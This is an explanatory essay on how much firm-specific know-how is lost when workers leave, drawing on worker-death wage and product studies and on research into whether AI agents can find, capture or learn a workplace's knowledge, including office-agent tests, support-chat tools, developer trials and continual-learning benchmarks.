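Grief is unlikely to explain this pattern. If a death made the workplace less attractive, the firm might have to pay people more to stay, but more of them should also have left. Promotions into the dead worker's job explain at most about a third of the rise in pay. Longer hours are harder to rule out, because for most years the records show only whether people worked full-time or part-time.

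### Who gains and who loses

The gains went mainly to people who could do the dead worker's job. Colleagues in the same broad occupation group earned €224 more in the first year and those in other groups earned €152 more, but only the gain in the same group lasted.

The average effect hides pay losses among some coworkers when the worker who died had unusual skills. In the 2022 version, the death of someone in a highly specialised occupation raised the yearly pay of colleagues in the same occupational group by €322 and lowered the pay of those in other groups by €364. For example, if the only person who understands a firm's payment software dies, the other clerks become more valuable, while warehouse staff who depend on suppliers being paid on time may get less done. In the 2024 version, pay in other occupations also fell after the deaths of managers and highly skilled workers, but there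 were few such deaths and the estimates are imprecise.

"Specialised" here means that pay in the occupation rises steeply with experience, whoever the employer is. The closest measure of firm-specific knowledge is the dead worker's tenure. Only the deaths of workers with more than ten years at the firm led to a statistically clear rise in colleagues' pay over the full five years. This is consistent with long-serving staff knowing things that others don't, but the estimates in the 2022 version were too imprecise to show that the effect differed by tenure.

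### From a pay rise to a replacement cost

A firm that could hire an equally good clerk tomorrow at the going wage would have no reason to pay the remaining clerks more. The size of the raise therefore reveals something about how costly it is to replace people. In the simplest calculation by Jäger and colleagues, firms paid each remaining worker an extra €534 over five years, and in return each stayed for an extra 0.022 years on average. Keeping one worker for one more year therefore cost

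€534 ÷ 0.022 ≈ €24,300

which is not far short of a year's pay.

Their main estimate comes from a model in which a firm can fill its posts by keeping staff or by hiring. To keep one more person, it must pay her wage, w, and also give a raise to everyone who would have stayed anyway. To hire one more, it must pay the newcomer's wage, m, and the replacement cost, c. A firm that wants to spend as little as possible uses both methods until they cost the same:

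w + (w − m) ÷ η = m + c, so c = (w − m) × (1 + η) ÷ η

η measures how strongly people's decisions to stay respond to pay. The researchers estimated it at 0.3 to 0.4, which is low. With η at 0.35, widening the pay gap between existing staff and newcomers by 10% would keep only about 3.4% more of the staff. A firm that pays this premium for so little extra retention must find hiring expensive. A gap of €12,000 a year would imply a replacement cost of about €46,000.

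In most versions of the model, the replacement cost was between €46,000 and €88,000, or 1.5 to 2.8 years' pay. It was 0.65 years' pay when the model allowed for part of the raise being payment for longer hours. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about things the records don't show. The preferred version assumes that demand for the firm's products falls by 2% when their price rises by 1%. If demand falls by 5% instead, the replacement cost rises to 4.4 years' pay, but the model then implies that newcomers earn minus €63,000 a year. Jäger and colleagues chose 2% partly because it gives plausible wages.

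| Basis of the estimate | Cost of replacing one worker, in years' pay |
|---|---|
| Usual estimates of hiring and training costs | about 0.08 |
| German deaths, if part of the raise paid for longer hours | 0.65 |
| German deaths, simple calculation | roughly 1 |
| German deaths, most versions of the model | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| German deaths, stronger response of customers to prices | 4.4 |

Jäger and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence that the cost is large. Kline and others compared what firms pay new and existing workers and estimated the cost at 1.27 years' pay. Isen found that when workers in the United States died, their firms lost more revenue than they saved in wages, and estimated that workers were paid 15 to 25% less than they produced.

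### Why ordinary estimates are so much lower

For ordinary jobs, the usual figure is about one month's pay, and Jäger and colleagues cite Kuhn and Yu's 2021 study of retail teams among the work that supports it. The invented clerk shows how such a sum could arise. She earns $3,750 a month and produces $50,000 a year. The cost of replacing her might consist of:

- **An empty post.** If it takes two months to fill, the firm loses about $8,300 of output and saves $7,500 in wages, a net loss of about $800.
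- **The newcomer's lost output.** Someone who knows the trade might start 7% below full productivity and catch up over eight months, as the Danish managers' answers suggest. That costs about $1,200.
- **Training by colleagues.** If they spend two hours of a 40-hour week helping him during those eight months, the firm loses about $1,700 of their output.

The total is about $3,700, or one month's pay. The two hours and the length of the vacancy are guesses. With these figures, the vacancy is the smallest cost, because the firm stops paying the clerk when she stops producing.

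The German estimates of the cost of replacing a worker range from 8 to 33 months' pay. Jäger and Heining argue that surveys miss three costs: the raises that keep other staff from leaving, the tacit knowledge that newcomers acquire only with time, and the loss of someone known to suit the job. The German figure is also the cost of one more replacement at a small firm that already hires two or three people a year. Under the model's assumption that each extra hire costs more than the last, an average replacement should cost less.

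The 2022 paper cites Polanyi on tacit knowledge, but neither version measures it, so the evidence is indirect. Colleagues' pay stayed higher for longer than the model predicted, which would make sense if a newcomer needs several years to become as useful as the person they replaced. When the researchers allowed for newcomers being more likely to leave, a quarter of the discrepancy disappeared. Another possible explanation is that firms find it awkward to take back a raise.

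### Thin labour markets

The modelled cost was about twice as high where the outside labour market was thin, meaning that the dead worker's occupation made up a smaller share of the region's workforce than of the country's. In a thin market, a firm has fewer suitable candidates nearby, so it has more reason to hold on to its staff. Colleagues in the same occupation got a first-year raise of €187 in thin markets and €122 in thick ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 2022 version found a much larger and statistically clear difference for specialised occupations, but the 2024 version found no strong evidence of it.

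Even a conclusive result would reveal little about local knowledge. An outside candidate won't know which supplier bills twice, however many accounts clerks live in the region. If firms lost only local knowledge when a worker died, replacing that worker should cost about the same everywhere. A higher cost in thin labor markets suggests that firms also lose scarce skills that other employers want. An AI agent that already had those skills would remove that part of the cost, but the firm would still have to teach it the local knowledge.

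### Products that a firm no longer starts

Wages show what a firm will pay to limit the damage, but not which work suffers. Akerman and Holzheu (2026) studied the work itself in *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, using Swedish records from 1997 to 2019 that link manufacturing workers to their employers and show what each firm made, in 236 product categories. They used the causes of death in the Swedish death registry to select about 2,000 deaths from causes such as strokes, cardiac arrests and accidents.

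For each worker who died, the researchers counted the years spent at earlier employers that made a given product. If a worker had spent five years at firms that made glass bottles and none at firms that made furniture, her death should make her present employer less likely to start making bottles, but not furniture. Comparing products within a firm helps separate the effect of losing her knowledge from the effect of an empty post, which would presumably delay both products.

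Akerman and Holzheu found that each lost year of experience with a product cut the chance that the firm began making it that year by 0.13 percentage points. The average loss of 5.33 years therefore cut the chance by 0.7 points, or 27% of the usual 2.5% or so. The effect grew in the following year and then faded. University-educated workers' experience mattered about twice as much. The effect was much smaller in the firm's main product category, presumably because colleagues and established routines already held the knowledge. Results were similar at firms that did not replace the worker, so the disruption of training a newcomer does not explain them.

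They then asked how much of the loss grew with the dead worker's years of experience. Losing anyone with experience of a product reduced their measure of its sales growth by 0.078, and each year of that experience reduced it by 0.0134:

5.33 × 0.0134 ÷ 0.078 ≈ 92%

For starting new products, the share was 58%. They interpret these shares as knowledge that workers could take to another employer, and the remainder as knowledge tied to the current firm. The sales figure needs caution because the average firm made about two of the 236 product types. Nearly all combinations of firm and product therefore had no sales, and the measure must partly reflect products that firms started or dropped.

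The small remainder also does not show that firm-specific knowledge matters little. The researchers counted only experience from earlier employers, so their measure covers only what workers can carry between firms. A worker who knew how to get a new product approved within the company would have helped with both bottles and furniture, so her death would hurt both, and comparing the two would largely miss the loss. Output per worker fell by about 3% across the firm in the year after a death, which could partly reflect lost knowledge of this kind but could equally come from the empty post.

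### Colleagues who carry on

A firm can also prepare for losing people. *Filling the Gap*, published in *Management Science*, follows about 3,500 people who had shared a patent with one of 845 German inventors in the ten years before that inventor died unexpectedly. As in Jäger's study, each death has a matched comparison. The paper measures how many patents each surviving inventor filed per year over the eight years after the death.

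Losing a collaborator who worked elsewhere reduced an inventor's output by 0.08 patents a year, about 12% of the average of 0.65. Losing one at the same workplace had no detectable effect. The proposed explanation is that an employer can replace its own staff and keep their knowledge, but cannot do either for another organisation's staff.

To test this, the researchers measured how well each organisation manages knowledge. Among the patents that cite the organisation's own earlier patents, they calculated the share that have no inventor in common with the patents cited. If 100 patents cite earlier work from the same organisation and 14 share an inventor with it, the score is 0.86. A high score suggests that people can use a colleague's discovery without needing that colleague. The researchers measured hiring ability by the share of inventors who had joined in the past year.

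The death of a colleague at the same workplace clearly reduced the survivors' output where both scores were low, but output rose where both were high. After a death, inventors at workplaces with high knowledge scores filed more patents that built on the organisation's own work, and those at workplaces that hired a lot filed more patents with new colleagues. Good management had limits, though. Losing one of the most productive inventors hurt colleagues at the same workplace, while losing one of the least productive helped them.

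These results suggest that some knowledge can outlast the person who had it, but *Filling the Gap* studies a favourable case. Patents describe in writing what an inventor discovered, while an accounts office keeps no comparable record of which invoices look wrong. The scores are also indirect, since a large organisation may score well on citations only because it has more inventors, and one that hires a lot may just be growing. The study counts only the survivors' patents, so even a workplace whose remaining inventors were unaffected lost whatever the dead inventor would have produced.

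### One person goes and the others stay

All three studies measure the loss of one person from a workplace where most colleagues remain. Those colleagues know much of what that person knew, cover the work and teach the successor. The German wage study excludes firms where several people died in one year, so its estimates cannot show what a firm would lose by replacing a whole team with agents at once.

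A death is also harder on a firm than most departures in one respect, because nobody can plan for it or call the person afterwards. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent can keep her on for three months to answer questions. But Jäger and Heining point out that a worker who moves to a competitor may take colleagues with her, and those who stay may learn from her departure that other firms pay better.

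### Telling lost knowledge from an empty post

When a clerk dies, the firm loses her labor and her knowledge on the same day. To measure the two losses separately, a researcher would need cases in which a firm loses only one. If a clerk on parental leave still answers colleagues' calls, the firm loses her labor but can still use her knowledge. If an agency clerk with ten years in the trade starts the morning after a death, the firm replaces the labor but not the dead clerk's knowledge of the firm. Any remaining shortfall would reflect that missing knowledge, or the fact that the dead clerk suited the job better.

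Comparing clerks with the same total experience but different tenure would help with that last ambiguity. If the shortfall were much larger after the death of a clerk with ten years at the firm than after the death of one with three, a good match would be a less likely explanation, because a good match should be apparent well before the tenth year.

The Swedish comparison between products could also be made within a single office. Suppose that the clerk who died had handled half of the suppliers for eight years and a colleague had handled the rest. The successor takes over some suppliers from each of them, with the same training and hours for both groups. He can ask the colleague about her former suppliers but has nobody to ask about the dead clerk's. If he makes more payment errors with the dead clerk's suppliers, the excess measures what only the dead clerk knew. The time it takes for the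 two error rates to converge would show how long the office needs to relearn it.

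## How much of a firm's know-how can be found in its records or captured from its workers

A firm would lose less know-how when a clerk left if its files already contained what she knew, or if a model could learn it from the record of her work. Nobody has measured how much know-how either method would recover, but researchers have tested parts of the problem. The easiest part to test is whether agents can find what a company has written down.

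### Finding what a company has written down

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, built a simulated pharmaceutical company from records that a real one had donated, rewriting them so that nothing matched a real product or person. In each run, an agent takes the place of one employee on one date and can open whatever that employee could have opened then. For quality control staff, this meant 775 files, most of them on shared drives. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks about events in the company's history, such as auditing a change of supplier or assessing a product's shelf life. The finished documents had to meet 72 criteria in total. A language model scored the documents on most of the criteria, and experts who rechecked a sample of the scores agreed with 94% of them.

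The study covered 192 runs with three models, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In half the runs, the agent could see everything the employee could see. In the other half, as in most tests of office agents, it saw only the files that one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine.

| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
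| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well either way, so the hundreds of irrelevant files did not confuse them. They did worse with the full set because they more often missed what they needed. When they missed it, they still met about 23% of the criteria, by some other route or by a good guess. If they had found the evidence in the full set as often as they did among the hand-picked files, their score would have been

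0.9045 × 84.2% + 0.0955 × 23.2% ≈ 78.4%

which is slightly more than they achieved with the hand-picked files. Searching therefore accounts for the whole difference.

Some agents search much better than others. When given everything the employee could see, Claude Opus 5 met 79.5% of the criteria, more than either of the other agents met when given what an expert had selected. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

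Knowing which nine files out of 775 matter is local knowledge, and the experts had only part of it. In one task, defending a validation, agents scored 13 points lower with the hand-picked files, although they read the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that an agent needs to make sense of the evidence. This would fit Polanyi's view that people rely on things they do not attend to. The two experts also picked different files for five of the eight tasks, and swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the score by 6.6 points on average. Even a firm's best clerk is likely to leave gaps when listing the documents an agent will need.

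The study could not test unwritten knowledge, because the researchers had made sure that the evidence was in the files. Before the runs, two more reviewers checked whether an employee's files contained enough to meet each criterion. They found one real gap among the 72 criteria, which the researchers fixed. This check does not measure how much of a firm's know-how is on file, because the experts wrote tasks about events that the company's records described. A matter that two people settled over the phone could hardly have become a task. Drug companies also have to document their work far more thoroughly than an accounts office does. The agents had no colleagues to ask. With only eight tasks from one company, the true difference in scores could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

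### Learning from recordings of good workers

Some knowledge that nobody has written down still shows in what people do. The best evidence that a model can pick it up comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. *Generative AI at Work* followed 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. From late 2020 the company gradually introduced a tool that followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Some workers got the tool months before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups over the same period.

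Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced. The best and most experienced workers became only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

The pattern follows from how the tool was trained. Its developer started with a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and trained it further on the company's recorded chats. The records included whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the worker was a top performer. Training favoured the kinds of reply that went with good results. Suppose the best workers ask any customer with a payroll error whether he has recently changed banks, and so solve the problem in five minutes instead of the half hour others need. A model trained on thousands of such chats will tend to suggest that question, even if no manual mentions it and the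 best workers could not say why they ask it. A novice who follows the suggestion saves 25 minutes, while a worker who already asked the question gains nothing.

Other results support this. Workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. Weaker workers' messages became closer in wording to those of stronger workers. During outages, people who had been using the tool still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions and not merely copied them.

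This is the clearest case of a firm getting know-how from its workers without asking them for it, as Chatterji and colleagues expect firms to do. The best workers supplied the examples but got almost no benefit, and the study raises the question of whether firms should pay them for their data.

But a support desk is an unusually good place to capture workers' know-how, because the whole job passes through the chat window and the company knows within the hour whether a reply worked. Even so, the tool helped most with moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the model had too few chats about the rarest ones to learn from. The clerk in the invented example stops perhaps a few dozen suspicious invoices a year, which is probably also too few for a model to learn from.

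The study also can't separate knowledge of the company's own software from skills useful on any support desk, such as calming an angry customer. Workers controlled every reply, so the results do not show that a model could have done the job alone. The tool dates from about two years before ChatGPT. A 2026 model would probably learn more from the same chats, but it would also start with far more knowledge of customer support.

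### What developers know about their own projects

Software developers leave a fuller record than almost anyone, because the code shows every decision that survived. Even so, people who have worked on a project for years know things about it that a reader of the code would miss. The trial that Patel raised with Amodei bears on how much this matters. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it in early 2025, and AI seemed to slow down experienced developers.

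Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, usually the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

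METR thought unwritten knowledge was one likely cause of the slowdown. Developers often remarked that the AI did not know what they knew about the project. One explained that a model could not tell that a particular line of code had to stay because older versions depended on it. The slowdown was also greater on the kinds of tasks developers had done before, where they had more private knowledge. But METR also blamed the size of the projects, developers' excessive faith in the tools, and the tools' unreliability, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The trial cannot show how much of the 19% slowdown came from each cause.

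That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, but METR thought both understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The returning developers presumably knew their projects as well as before, so their private knowledge had not stopped better tools from helping them, either because the tools worked out more from the code or because the developers had learned what to tell them.

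In both trials, a person who knew the project could supply what the AI lacked. METR also had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 such tasks alone. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for use, mostly because it lacked tests or documentation or ignored the project's formatting and quality standards. A careful newcomer could have learned most of those standards by reading the existing code. As in the pharmaceutical company, much of the trouble came from failing to use the record rather than from gaps in it.

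### Writing knowledge down for agents

A firm can also ask its staff to write down what they know for agents to use. In 2026 the usual format is the skill, a package of instructions, examples and small programs that an agent loads when a task requires it. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a set of 87 skills at Yahoo, where Bakal works. Each is meant to contain everything an agent needs for one action, including the purpose, the procedure, the tools, the applicable rules, what to do next and a program that checks the result.

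In the invented clerk's office, a skill for courier invoices would tell the agent to skip the search for a purchase order and send large amounts to the deputy. A second skill, for the weekly payment run, could include a program that rejects any date other than a Thursday. The agent would then be unable to break the treasury team's report, even if it did not know the report existed. For that kind of knowledge, a skill may work better than a new colleague's memory.

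In an anonymous survey, 67 Yahoo engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, or about 6% of a 40-hour week. People are poor judges of such savings. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, an error several times as large as the saving the Yahoo engineers estimated.

Many software projects now keep a file of notes for agents, often called AGENTS.md, and tests of these simpler instruction files have given conflicting results. Bakal cites one study by Liu and others in which the files cut agents' running time by 28%, and another by Gloaguen and others in which agents completed fewer tasks with the files and cost over 20% more to run. An agent may finish sooner and be wrong more often, but the findings on cost are hard to reconcile. Bakal blames loosely written files and thinks a stricter format would help.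 The Yahoo survey does not test this, because it asked engineers about their experience and did not compare the agents' work with and without the format.

In a study of 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects, which Bakal also cites, only 14.5% specified any rules on security or governance. Some projects may have no such rules, or may keep them elsewhere. But people may also forget to write down rules that seldom matter, as the clerk might forget the payment run because nobody has moved it in years.

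Willingness may not be the main difficulty. Gabriel Szulanski studied how practices spread within companies and found, in Bakal's summary, that lack of motivation was less often the obstacle than not knowing exactly why a practice worked, recipients lacking the background to use it, or the two sides getting on badly. The clerk may know that the run has to stay on Thursday but not know about the treasury report. An agent that learned the rule from her would then not know when it had become obsolete.

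### Whether workers will let an AI use their expertise

Until recently nobody had tested whether workers hold back more from an AI than from a colleague. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did so with 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each worked for about an hour on an invented problem from their own field, such as a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. The workers wrote down what they would do and why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned all this into a list of reusable points, which the workers could correct. Finally, they decided whether to release the material to a company's repository. Half learned that other professionals would use it, and half that AI systems would.

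Of the 31 people asked to share with other professionals, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI systems (76.7%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people its size is uncertain. Among those who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their solution and 87% released their reasoning, but only 65% released the conversations, which some thought too personal or too easy to take out of context. The pattern was similar among people who shared with professionals.

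Five people in the AI group mentioned being replaced, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise (4.1 versus 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Both groups said they would share more if they received credit and could correct or withdraw their contributions, and the AI group said so more strongly.

If about a quarter of workers refuse, how much a firm loses depends on how many people know the same thing. Knowledge that only one clerk has would be lost 23% of the time. If two clerks have it and decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.233 × 0.233, or about 5%, although colleagues who share a grievance would not decide independently. The theory of withholding also predicts that a firm is vulnerable where only one worker has the knowledge.

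Workers in a real office would probably be more reluctant to share what they know. The participants had no jobs at stake in the invented company, and Song and colleagues think people may share more readily in a paid study. Most participants also did not guess the study's purpose until they had finished writing, so they had no reason to leave anything out. A clerk whose manager asks her to train an agent knows the purpose from the start. If she agreed to everything but left something out, an experiment that counts permissions would record her as willing.

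The study also asked people for general expertise, because the company was fictional and nobody had local knowledge of it. Sharing general expertise could lower a worker's value to every employer, while sharing local knowledge puts only her present job at risk. It is not obvious which she would guard more closely.

### Reports that workers hide what they know

Press reports suggesting that hiding expertise from AI is already common rely on a survey about something slightly different. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reported that 35% of workers were "gatekeeping" knowledge to protect their job security and that 38% were reluctant to train others in their personal strengths. Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* drew on the same survey but said that more than a third hoarded expertise because they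 feared AI would replace them.

Both figures come from Adaptavist, a technology consultancy that helps companies to work better with digital tools. According to its press release, Adaptavist's *'Quiet cracking' crisis*, the research firm Attest questioned 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany in August 2025. The difference in motive matters because people kept useful knowledge to themselves long before AI, in response to rivals, redundancies or a new manager, so a worker who wants to protect her job may not be worried about AI. Both figures also concern what people share with colleagues, and don't measure how much anyone withheld or whether the firm already had it on file.

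The 35% looks high compared with the experiment, where only one person in 31 refused to share with other professionals. People may well share more readily with imaginary colleagues than with those who compete with them for promotion. The survey answer also covers both someone who once declined to explain a spreadsheet and someone who never shares what they know.

In September 2026, Michelle (2026) made a similar claim in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reporting that workers were withholding expertise from colleagues for fear that companies would train AI on it. By then some companies were asking for the knowledge openly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, interviewed Dan Adika, chief executive of the software company WalkMe, about what Adika calls a "company brain", a shared memory that lets agents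 work like well-trained employees. Adika compared helping to build one with "putting a sword on your neck", because a manager who needed ten people might then need three. His company sells software for adopting AI, so he has no obvious reason to frighten its customers' staff.

WalkMe asked 2,037 American workers whether they pretended to know about AI or passed off its work as their own, and fewer said they did than a year before. The survey, presented in Lichtenberg's article, does not settle whether people resist. Lichtenberg suggests that confident workers may hand over what they know without considering what they are giving up. That is the opposite of the hoarding described in the other reports, though both could be happening in the same office.

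Better evidence should come from a year-long field trial that began in July 2026, because its participants, unlike those in the experiment by Song and colleagues, will be making decisions about their real jobs. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes the trial, in which employees of a large consulting firm can build AI coworkers trained on their own knowledge. Half of the employees, chosen at random, receive credit for doing so through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion. The trial also randomly varies whether the firm combines similar AI coworkers, which could matter if people share less when their knowledge will be pooled with others'.

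### How to measure the recorded share

The trial should show whether credit makes people contribute more, but working out what share of their know-how they contribute would also require knowing how much they had. *Labor as Capital* (2026), a working paper by Cullen and two co-authors that Song and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring that share. It uses surveys of workers to document gaps between their expertise and what their organisations have captured. Surveys can find what workers know they know, but they will miss whatever the clerk has never put into words or has decided not to mention.

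Researchers could measure this directly by giving 100 invoices that the clerk handled last year to experienced clerks from other firms, who know the trade but not the office. One group would get only the invoices. A second group would also get everything the office had on file about each invoice, gathered in advance so that poor searching was not mistaken for missing knowledge. A third group would get the files and could also question the clerk. The researchers would score each decision by whether the payment turned out to be right, not by whether it matched the clerk's decision, because the clerk makes mistakes too.

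Suppose that the first group gets 68 invoices right, the second 83, the third 92 and the clerk herself 98. Local knowledge is then worth 30 invoices in a hundred, and the share of it on file is

(83 − 68) ÷ (98 − 68) = 50%

Her answers supply another 9 of the 30, or 30%. The remaining 20% is what she could not or would not say. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the exercise with clerks who are about to retire and have no job to protect. They could also add a model trained on her past decisions, as the support-desk tool was trained on recorded chats. If the model supplied part of the remaining 20%, her decisions would contain know-how that her answers did not.

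The day on which the payment run must happen would probably never come up in a sample of 100 ordinary invoices, although a mistake about it could cost more than all the other errors together. The researchers would therefore need to add past incidents that did real damage and weight each decision by what an error costs the firm. They would also need to study several kinds of firm, because the results could differ greatly between a drug company that documents everything for its regulator and a family business with one bookkeeper.

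None of this needs new technology, but it takes a lot of experts' time. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 and 110 hours of expert work on eight tasks, even though everything they were looking for was already in the files.

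## Whether agents improve with experience in one workplace

By working at the firm for a while, as a new clerk does, an agent might also learn what the files lack and what the staff won't share. To test whether agents improve this way, researchers need to compare how well the same agent does a series of related jobs with and without its notes from earlier jobs.

A run without notes is needed because an agent's score can rise for reasons other than learning. Suppose an agent in the invented clerk's office handles 70% of invoices correctly in January and 85% in June. It may have learned the office's ways, but the supplier may also have upgraded the model in April, or the June invoices may have been simpler. If a copy of the agent that starts every morning with empty notes reaches 82% in June, the notes account for three of the fifteen points.

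*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes the comparison as

ΔPₜ = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

where P is performance on job t, either by an agent that keeps its experience (stateful) or by one whose experience the researchers have wiped (reset). Two further comparisons make the test stricter. An agent with the whole record of its past jobs in its context window shows whether the notes do more than the raw history would. An agent that can search a fixed set of documents shows whether learning on the job does more than a good handbook would.

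### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on related jobs and lets them keep notes, but it has no comparison run without the notes. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", which cover 89 roles, from finance to chip design. Each ladder has five assignments in one imagined workplace, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills throughout, even from one ladder to another.

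In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design that other engineers keep updating. Its assignments are:

1. The team lead asks what moving to the latest version would involve. The agent lists every connection and setting that has changed, and works out which of the newer bug fixes affect the team's chip.
2. The firmware lead asks whether the chip counts completed instructions correctly. The agent goes back to its list of fixes, runs a test program on a simulated chip and explains each wrong count.
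3. The team decides to keep the old version and add the fixes itself. The agent found in the first assignment that one fix needs a signal the old version lacks, so it has to adapt that fix. It then reruns its earlier tests to show that nothing else has changed.
4. The security architect has to approve the patched design. The agent rechecks its list and tests the security fixes, while keeping its own patches working.
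5. The company owes customers a notice of known faults in two chips it has already sold, one of which contains an even older version. The agent reruns its tests on that version and finds out when each bug first appeared.

A human engineer would do the fifth job better for having done the first four. The agent also has to build on its earlier findings, but it can do much of that by opening its old files, which stay in place between assignments. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or grading criteria refer to files from an earlier level. These ladders test whether an agent can use its own past work, and are a weaker test of knowledge it never wrote down.

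The researchers ran the whole exam twice with each of 17 combinations of model and harness. In one run, the agent could submit each assignment once. In the other, an agent that failed learned which broad category of requirement it had missed and could revise and resubmit its work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission. With feedback and a revision, it cleared 47.7% and finished 23.3% of the ladders.

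| Level | Average number of requirements | Ladders cleared to this level, one submission | Ladders cleared to this level, with feedback and a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 79% | 86% |
| 2 | 22 | 49% | 57% |
| 3 | 26 | 38% | 39% |
| 4 | 31 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 37 | 20% | 23% |

These figures don't measure learning. An agent passes a level only if it meets every requirement, so small errors add up. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently, and never learns anything. It would pass 0.97¹⁹, or 56%, of the first levels and 0.97³⁷, or 32%, of the fifth levels it reached, and it would finish fewer than 2% of the ladders. To finish 23% of them, it would have to meet about 98.9% of the requirements. Grading adds some noise too. The language model that graded the work agreed with human graders on 96.9% of requirements, so it disagreed on about one in 32, and an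 average level has 27 requirements.

With one submission per level, the typical system passed the second level on 50% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level on 75% of those where it had passed the fourth. This rise looks like learning, but it would happen without any, because the hard ladders drop out early. Suppose 100 ladders include 50 easy ones, where the agent passes any level 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, where it passes 20% of the time. It passes 50 first levels, 40 of them on easy ladders. It then passes 34 of the 50 second levels it reaches (68%) and 26 of the 34 third levels (76%).

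Feedback and a revision raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain is also weak evidence of learning, because correcting a piece of work after someone points out its faults improves only that piece of work. Lasting improvement would show up in better first submissions on later assignments. Measuring what the agent's notes contributed would require wiping them before each ladder and holding everything else fixed. The researchers describe this comparison but did not run it.

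The results depended on the harness, the software around the model. With feedback, the same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may have kept better notes, or it may just have given the models better tools.

### Runs with the memory removed

In *Holding a Steady Course*, Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without retained knowledge on SkillFlow, a set of 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in each family follow a similar workflow and get progressively harder. The agent attempts each task once, in order, and starts each new family with no retained knowledge.

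The KEEL system relies on automatic checks of which parts of each finished task were right. It turns what worked into skills and what failed into lessons, and it tracks the evidence for every claim in a skill. In the clerk's office, the claim that courier invoices need no purchase order might start as provisional. KEEL would mark it confirmed once the agent had relied on it and the payment had passed its checks, and would hide it if a later check contradicted it.

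| Model | Tasks passed with no retained knowledge | With SkillFlow's own method | With KEEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 53.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | – | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | – | 28.9% |

The KEEL results are good evidence that retained knowledge can help. Opus 4.6 passed 36 more tasks with KEEL than without it. The timing of the gains also supports this. On the first task of a family, when there was nothing to remember, KEEL did no better than SkillFlow's own method. From the second task to the eighth, it beat the agents without retained knowledge by an average of 11.9 points. But GPT-5.4 passed only seven more of the 166 tasks with KEEL, which could be luck, since it attempted each task once under each method.

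Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, did worse with retained knowledge than without it. It may have drawn the wrong lessons from its experience or misapplied good ones, but the results don't show which. Lessons from failures helped Opus 4.6 more than skills from successes. Its pass rate was 63.9% with lessons alone and 59.0% with skills alone. KEEL also raised the cost of a task from $0.19 to $0.80, which is still very little compared with a clerk's wage.

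Few offices could give an agent the feedback that KEEL needs. In accounts payable, nobody checks each payment item by item as soon as it goes out, and a duplicate may go unnoticed until the supplier's bookkeeper mentions it. Also, much of what the agents learned from the families was probably general skill in a type of task, which would be useful to any employer.

MetaClaw-Bench comes closer to testing local knowledge because the agent has to follow house rules. The benchmark, introduced in *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 934 questions and file-editing jobs spread over 44 simulated workdays, in two series of 30 and 14 days. The rules develop through feedback from a simulated user. For example, the agent must make a backup copy before changing a file, write times in a set format and begin file names with the date. *MetaClaw* compares a plain model, the same model with skills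 written after its failures, and a version that also had its weights trained on the agent's own work while the user was away.

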